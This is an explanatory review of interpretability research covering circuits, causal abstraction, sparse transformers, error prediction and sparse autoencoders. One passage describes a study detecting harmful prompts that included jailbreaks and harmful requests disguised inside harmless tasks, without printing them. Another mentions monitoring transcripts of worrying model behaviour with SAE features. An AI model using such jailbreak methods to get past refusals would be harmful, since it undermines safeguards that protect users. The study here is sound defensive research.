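Such a strict test is hard to run in full. Miller and colleagues point out that it has to treat every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The result is also still an average. An appendix to the method, *Causal scrubbing*, defines the behaviour to be explained as the expected value of some quantity over a set of inputs, so the average can still hide a rare failure.

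### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect result on such tests may not settle which explanation is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

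A network could compute XOR from simpler operations in many ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then check whether either is true. The two methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

Like Wang and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues looked for a circuit before interpreting it. They ran every possible circuit in the network in isolation, and 85 of them computed XOR without error. They then listed every way to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logical operations that fitted the activations, and found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

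Next they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could be carrying it out. This time they required the network and the algorithm to respond alike to interventions. This criterion comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly summarises a network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches. Both algorithms fitted the same network, each in several places.

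These counts somewhat overstate the variety. The network has only 18 connections, so many of the 85 circuits must overlap. Those circuits also only had to give the right outputs. But the 159 matches passed a test based on interventions as well, and they include two different accounts of the intermediate steps.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, up to about four, which gives some reason to hope that a language model with thousands of tasks allows fewer rival explanations. They accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects rival explanations to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

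*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work on language models in which an automatic method found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrased the prompts. The paper proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays stable under small changes to the examples.

Any of the 85 circuits can be used to predict the XOR network's outputs, but someone who claims to have found the procedure that the network follows needs a reason to prefer one. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a circuit.

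### Networks trained to have few connections

All these studies tried to untangle a network that had already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained networks to have fewer connections, with most weights exactly zero. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others.

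Gao and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other activation replaced by its average. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task fell sharply when they ablated only its circuit.

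Some circuits were simple enough to describe completely, such as the one for quotation marks, which has nine connections. One neuron near the start of the network responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the answer.

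Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and the model treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. But the same number of open brackets produces a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Explaining this sparse model also revealed the same error in dense models of similar ability, whose inner workings nobody had analyzed.

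Small circuits can still be misleading. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on small models trained on simple stories, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But it also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a sentence opening about a girl or woman and "is" after one about a boy or man. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

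The same replication used a simplified name task, with sentences such as "When Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him". The right rule is to match the pronoun to the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked just as well. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it was evidently following the right rule. But many of the 77 circuits that performed well enough on the pruning examples followed the wrong rule, and so differed from the model they were supposed to explain. As with the BERT models, a good score on one set of sentences didn't show which of two rules was being followed.

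The replication attributes the problem to the pruning program, not to sparse training. Its circuits may also be less faithful because it set ablated activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Gao and colleagues report that their own circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined the weights more directly and found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

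Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also makes it less capable. Using a larger sparse model improves this trade-off, but they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

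The main objection, which Gao and colleagues raise themselves, is that a sparse model is a new model, so explaining it does not explain the dense models that people use. Part of their reply is a hope that both kinds of model learn similar circuits, and the shared bracket error is some evidence for this. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark instead of the correct double one. A second experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

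Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. A bridge shows that a change in one model has a matching effect in the other, but not that both compute the answer in the same way. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by breaking an existing model's weights into sparse pieces instead of training a separate model.

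## Predicting errors on new data from a model's internal variables

Gao and colleagues predicted from a single circuit that their model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. If researchers could regularly make predictions like this, they would know which answers to distrust when a model's inputs change. An aggregate score on familiar inputs doesn't identify those answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their method relies on causal abstraction, the theory behind the matches Méloux and colleagues found between algorithms and their XOR network.

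### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents its theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories, explanations that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and specifies which activations hold each one. The researcher then swaps those activations between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

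Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher proposes that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$, and that a certain group of neurons holds $S$. The researcher runs the network on a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 7), for which $S$ is 9, then copies the group's activations from the source run into the base run. If the proposal is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct total for either input. The expected answer would be different under other proposals.

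| What the swapped activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $b + c$ | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| $a$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final total | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

This is activation patching with an exact prediction for every swap. One swap could match by luck, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

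$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps where network and algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

A variable often has no neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that run across many neurons. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are the chosen directions, at right angles and of length one, a swap produces the activations

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{base}} - Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

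Suppose two neurons have the values (4, 2) in the base run and (7, 3) in the source run, and the variable lies along the direction in which both rise equally. The parts along that direction are (3, 3) and (5, 5), so the swap gives (4, 2) − (3, 3) + (5, 5) = (6, 4). The swap leaves the difference between the two neurons at 2, which preserves any information that the difference carries. A program adjusts $Q$ until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts, and researchers then measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

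### Why reading a variable is not enough

A probe would be much simpler than all this, but it can succeed on a variable that the network never uses. Suppose the network keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate neurons and then adds them. A probe that takes weighted sums of activations can compute $a - b$ perfectly, with weights of 1, −1 and 0, but the subtraction happens in the probe, not in the network. If a researcher changes the first two neurons from 1 and 2 to 3 and 0, the difference goes from −1 to 3 while the network's total stays the same.

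*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists mistaking correlation for causation as the typical pitfall of probing and recommends following a probe with an intervention.

### Which answers will be wrong

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. They chose tasks for which earlier researchers had found at least part of the mechanism.

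| Task | What the model has to do | Variable inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Give the name that occurs only once | Whether that name came first or second |
| Prices | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | The result of each comparison |
| Countries | Name the country that a city is in | The country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option |
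| Harry Potter | Follow an instruction to pretend not to know the books | Whether to refuse |

The researchers created unfamiliar inputs by changing details that should not matter. For example, they replaced the currency symbol or used the names of ancient Chinese poets. The model's accuracy on the name task fell from 98 to 83 per cent with the poets' names. The researchers then tried to predict which individual answers were wrong.

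The main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model produced an answer through its usual internal variable. Suppose the model is given a prompt in an unfamiliar format and answers that Cusco is in Peru. The researchers copy the activations that normally hold the country from this run into runs on ordinary prompts about other cities that the model answered correctly. If those runs now produce "Peru", the method predicts that the original answer is right. If they don't, something else in the unfamiliar prompt probably produced the answer, and the method predicts an error. The researchers can make these predictions without knowing where Cusco is, but the method can miss errors, since a model that has learned the wrong country may store it in the usual place.

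Value probing, a method that requires less computation, trains a classifier to distinguish the variable's possible values, such as "first" and "second". It needs no examples of wrong answers. If the activations for a new input fall between the known values, the classifier has low confidence, and the method predicts an error.

The researchers compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. The other is a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. They measured success by AUROC, here the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

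On familiar inputs, knowing the mechanism often made little difference. The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on prices and 0.940 on Harry Potter, slightly above counterfactual simulation's 0.907 and 0.919. Simulation did clearly better on names, scoring 0.999 against 0.935 for confidence. Value probing ranged from 0.603 on countries to 0.888 on prices.

The ordering changed on unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the best of four versions of the confidence score for each change.

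| Change to the input | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries: different solved examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
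| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes Huang and colleagues tried. When they reworded the name task, the ordinary probe scored 0.444, worse than guessing. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

Further comparisons suggest that some of the advantage came from the mechanism itself. An ordinary probe did better when the researchers moved it from the last token to the activations that held the variable. With the Chinese names, its score rose from 0.607 to 0.806. On the country task, the researchers also varied the solved examples in the prompt. With Vietnamese cities as examples, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90 to 72 per cent, and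 confidence scored only 0.739, while simulation still scored 0.931.

The method is less useful when the known mechanism covers only part of the task. MMLU has questions on 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the researchers knew only how the model selects an option. Selecting option B in the normal way is little evidence that the model knows any law. AUROC also measures how well the method ranks answers, not how many are wrong, so a user would still need some graded answers to choose a cutoff. Simulation requires many extra runs for every answer, which is why Huang and colleagues did not apply it to a 70-billion-parameter model.

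### Prediction without a cause

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The rules classify strings such as "())(" differently, and the training data contained no such strings.

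Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagree, 66 models applied the counting rule every time, while 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. As with the BERT models tested on HANS, models with similar scores used different rules. Another 18 models judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because they would have got half the invalid ones wrong.

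Li and colleagues then looked at attention on familiar strings only. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions, as a check for nesting requires. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head followed the rule on most unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that followed the rule, 68 per cent had such a head.

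Yet many of these heads did not help to carry out the rule. The researchers ablated attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. In models with one type of nesting head, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected. In models with the more common type, it strengthened the rule, so the heads had been suppressing the behaviour they predicted. In a second experiment, 79 language models turned statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating the heads that produced it had almost no effect.

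Such heads can still help predict the behaviour, as a barometer helps predict the weather, while they remain correlated with it. Li and colleagues could establish such a correlation because they could check how hundreds of models behaved on unfamiliar strings, which someone with a single large language model cannot do. The correlation also weakened for models whose depth and training settings were absent from the data used to fit the predictor, and its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

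Interpreting the heads also did not improve the predictions. A classifier given simple attention statistics, with no information about nesting, scored 0.88 on randomly held-out models and 0.75 under new settings. A classifier given only depth and training settings scored 0.95 on the randomly held-out models, but 0.54, close to guessing, when the settings were new.

Li and colleagues also found a reason to distrust ablations run only on familiar data. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of 0.6 per cent but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. They suggest that backup circuits compensate for the removal on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

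### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that applied the same question to models that solve olympiad mathematics. The organisers planned to use at least eight of the best entries from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for mathematical language models. A participant's program receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as renaming the variables or adding irrelevant information. It has to predict whether the model will still solve the problem after the change.

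For each problem, mathematicians wrote a short program that calculates the answer from the problem's numbers, so the organisers can generate any number of variants with known answers. In one trial, rewording a problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100 to 60 per cent. Typing errors in another problem reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60 to 30 per cent. The organisers planned 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems, half of them never published. Running the test problems on eight models gives about 240 test cases.

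The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026. They had already tried two simple methods on one eight-billion-parameter model. A probe of the model's activations predicted robustness with 58 per cent accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Both results varied widely between rounds of testing, so the gap between them is uncertain.

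The rules allow programs to use output probabilities and other external statistics as well as activations, so a high score would show only that robustness is predictable. Showing that interpretability helped would require a comparison with methods that ignore the model's internals. The organisers also exclude cases where a change has no consistent effect, which makes the task easier than judging a model in ordinary use.

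### Can any algorithm match any network?

The most serious objection to causal abstraction concerns the mathematical map that translates between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps, which rotate the activations without bending them, but the theory itself doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the linearity restriction, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task.

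The proof shows how a sufficiently flexible map could do the algorithm's work. In the addition example, it would go as follows:

1. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input as 4, 5 and 7.
2. The map calculates $a + b = 9$ and stores the result in a coordinate of its own.
3. After a researcher swaps that coordinate into the base run, the reverse map picks whatever activations make the later layers answer 12.

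The swap succeeds perfectly even if the network never calculated $a + b$. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that each layer can produce any possible output if its activations are set appropriately. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models in practice.

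Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They compared Pythia language models with a simple algorithm for the name task, in which one variable records the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, IIA reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

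Probing researchers had faced the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to find. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues show that interventions, which were supposed to settle whether a model uses a piece of information, cannot do so without an assumption about how the model stores it.

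One reply is that a perfect map may exist but be useless on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and compare their proof to extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. A researcher can therefore require a map to work on inputs unlike those used to find it, and run the same search on a random network as a control. Lan and colleagues recommend such controls for interpretability experiments generally.

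Another reply is to allow only linear maps, as Huang and colleagues did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store information that way. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps. Their linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

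*Parasite Features* (2026) provides further evidence that linear maps can mislead. In its experiments, some maps imitated a proposed variable by linking causally unrelated features. For example, a more flexible kind of linear map could let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Linear maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either. In the network that keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ in separate neurons and adds them in one step, a linear swap of $a + b$ gives 12, and a linear swap of $b + c$ gives 13. Both algorithms pass every test, although the network does not carry out either one in stages.

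Predictions about new data can sometimes decide between rival explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation example in which a feature might represent either gender itself or a profession that stands in for it. Both interpretations are reproducible, but they predict different behaviour on out-of-distribution data. Predicting errors can similarly check the results of swap tests. Huang and colleagues found that variables with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, except when IIA was close to 100 per cent. Some activations in early layers passed nearly every swap test but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those variables correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

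## Sparse autoencoders, and the return to single neurons

Someone has to propose a variable before distributed alignment search can look for it. Many researchers wanted a method that would list a model's features without anyone proposing them first, and from 2023 they put much of their effort into the sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs kept improving on the metrics researchers used to judge them, but their features proved less useful than those metrics suggested.

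### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

Although neurons are the obvious parts of a network to study, many seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons by a shortage of space. If a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, it can give each feature a direction across several neurons and let the directions overlap. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can hold three features at 120 degrees to one another:

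$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only $A$ is present, with strength 2, the neurons hold (2, 0). A later part of the network can read off a feature by multiplying each value by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 2 for $A$ and −1 for both $B$ and $C$. Setting negative numbers to zero then removes the two false readings.

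The scheme gives wrong readings when several features occur together. If $A$ and $B$ are both present with a strength of 2, the neurons hold (1, 1.73), and each feature reads as 1 instead of 2. If all three features are present at that strength, the values cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. The first neuron takes part in all three features, so it would look polysemantic.

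*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. When researchers observe a polysemantic neuron, superposition is therefore only one possible cause.

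### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes a list of activations $x$ from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a much longer learned list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations for a common version:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

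The first equation, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction (a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its strength and adds them up to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts the tables $W$, the constants $b$ and the thresholds to minimise

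$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of features with nonzero strength and $\lambda$ is the amount each one adds to the penalty.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above, $\lambda$ is 0.05, and the activations are (1.9, 0.1). The table compares three ways of rewriting the activations.

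| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 3.62 | 0 | 3.62 |
| $A$ at 1.9 | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| $A$ at 1.96 and $B$ at 0.12 | (1.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The loss is lower with $A$ alone, so the SAE treats the remaining 0.1 as noise. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the loss would be lower with $A$ and $B$ together (0.002, compared with 0.011 for $A$ alone). The choice of $\lambda$ thus affects which features an SAE finds. Real SAEs are much larger. Some that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 features, with about 10 active at a time.

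A researcher can also steer a model with an SAE by setting one feature's strength to a chosen value and putting the result back into the model. In the example, raising $A$ from 1.9 to 5 and adding back the 0.1 that the SAE missed gives (5, 0.1).

Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so researchers had to judge SAEs by indirect measures. One was the reconstruction error at a given number of active features. Another was the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a written description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. A language model writes the description after reading texts on which the feature is active, and a model then uses it to predict where the feature is active in other texts.

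### The rise of SAEs

SAEs descend from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied SAEs to a language model with one layer. A rater scored that model's neurons for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. In 2024 Anthropic used SAEs to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model.

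Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2024 that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

The team later regretted relying on such measures. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a change of strategy in December 2025, it wrote that it could not tell what a lower but still imperfect reconstruction error meant. The team thought it would have learned faster from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on which success should indicate progress towards a goal that is hard to measure directly.

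### A test on harmful requests

The team had tried one such task in early 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. They expected that a classifier using only a few SAE features would pick up the main concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. On prompts unlike those it was trained on, it should then do better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation.

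They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions designed to get past a model's refusals. Others contained a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the request. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the request in capitals.

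The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

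The SAEs' reconstructions had also lost information that the task needed. The researchers found this by comparing ordinary probes trained on the reconstructed activations with probes on the originals.

| SAE | Performance lost on familiar test prompts | Performance lost on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

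On familiar prompts the loss is negligible, so a test on those alone would have suggested that the reconstruction kept everything important.

Smith and colleagues cautioned that this was only one task, and that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. But other teams had similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers only rarely beat simpler ones across a wide range of data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer SAE designs with better reconstruction had not improved correspondingly on such tasks. The researchers had several times been "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

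Smith and colleagues also found a fault in the usual interpretability score, which is an average over features. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 9,000 each respond to one rare pair of words and score 0.9. The other 1,000 are active on every token, do nearly all the reconstruction and score 0. The average is 0.81, although almost every feature active at any moment is unintelligible. Weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active brings the average close to zero. When the researchers changed the sparsity penalty to discourage features that are active very often, reconstruction got slightly worse, but the weighted interpretability score stayed the same or improved.

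### AxBench

Proponents also hoped that SAE features would be good for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. In the detection test, a method had to recognise texts containing a concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions.

A language model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

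$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit if the model constantly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
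| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAEs on both tests. Even a classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.914.

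Part of the problem was the labels. The 500 concepts came from a language model's descriptions of the SAE features, and these descriptions were often shallow. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, detection improved greatly but steering did not improve. The linear probe was also among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily work for steering.

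Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on posts in question-and-answer forums, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag. On several forums, the features they chose steered about as well as the LoRA models in AxBench, but still worse than prompting, which also improved with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they showed that some SAE features steer well, not that a typical one does. They add that prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow prompts. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model.

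### Good scores on random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers. In one version, they kept the trained table that turns tokens into numbers. They trained SAEs on each version, sampled 100 features from every SAE, and had a large language model describe and test them.

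The random networks had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings the descriptions of their features scored about as well as those from trained networks. Reconstruction figures were often similar too. The description scores fell to near chance only in a further control, where the researchers replaced each token in a trained model's input with fresh random numbers, so that the same word was represented differently each time it occurred.

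A likely explanation is that a random network still passes on which token it has received, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on the word "the", which is very easy to describe. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on a single token and 2 bits for one equally active on four. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but it did not rise in random networks.

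The trained models' features therefore differ from the random ones, but the usual score does not capture the difference. The score is less reliable as a check on larger models. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest models, and Anthropic had also found a clear gap in its one-layer model in 2023.

Barez and colleagues list several other faults of SAEs. Some features are never active, and others are duplicates. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features, so it is hard to regard either set as the features the model itself uses.

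### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Unlike probes and difference in means, SAEs need no labelled examples, and this helped Smith and colleagues notice a flaw in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions. The researchers corrected this and other differences in format before running the final comparison.

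That correction also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. The published figures therefore understate what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults more simply, by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

Google DeepMind's team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that people with a specific question are better off collecting examples and using a simpler method. Anthropic still uses SAEs for discovery. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers start with transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the active features, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts. This is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax.

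One proposed improvement is to average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a turn in 77 per cent of comparisons. However, the averaged features picked out the correct turn from ten 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary features, because averaging loses the exact words.

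### The claim that neurons were clean all along

SAEs were supposed to solve the problem of polysemantic neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the problem had never been as bad as it looked. Cammarata helped start the study of neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

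He now thinks researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence. The neuron for cats and cars, for instance, responded to a V shape that both share. He attributes the confusing neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 to faults in the network's design and to weak tools. When he retrained the model with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

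Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron expands from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

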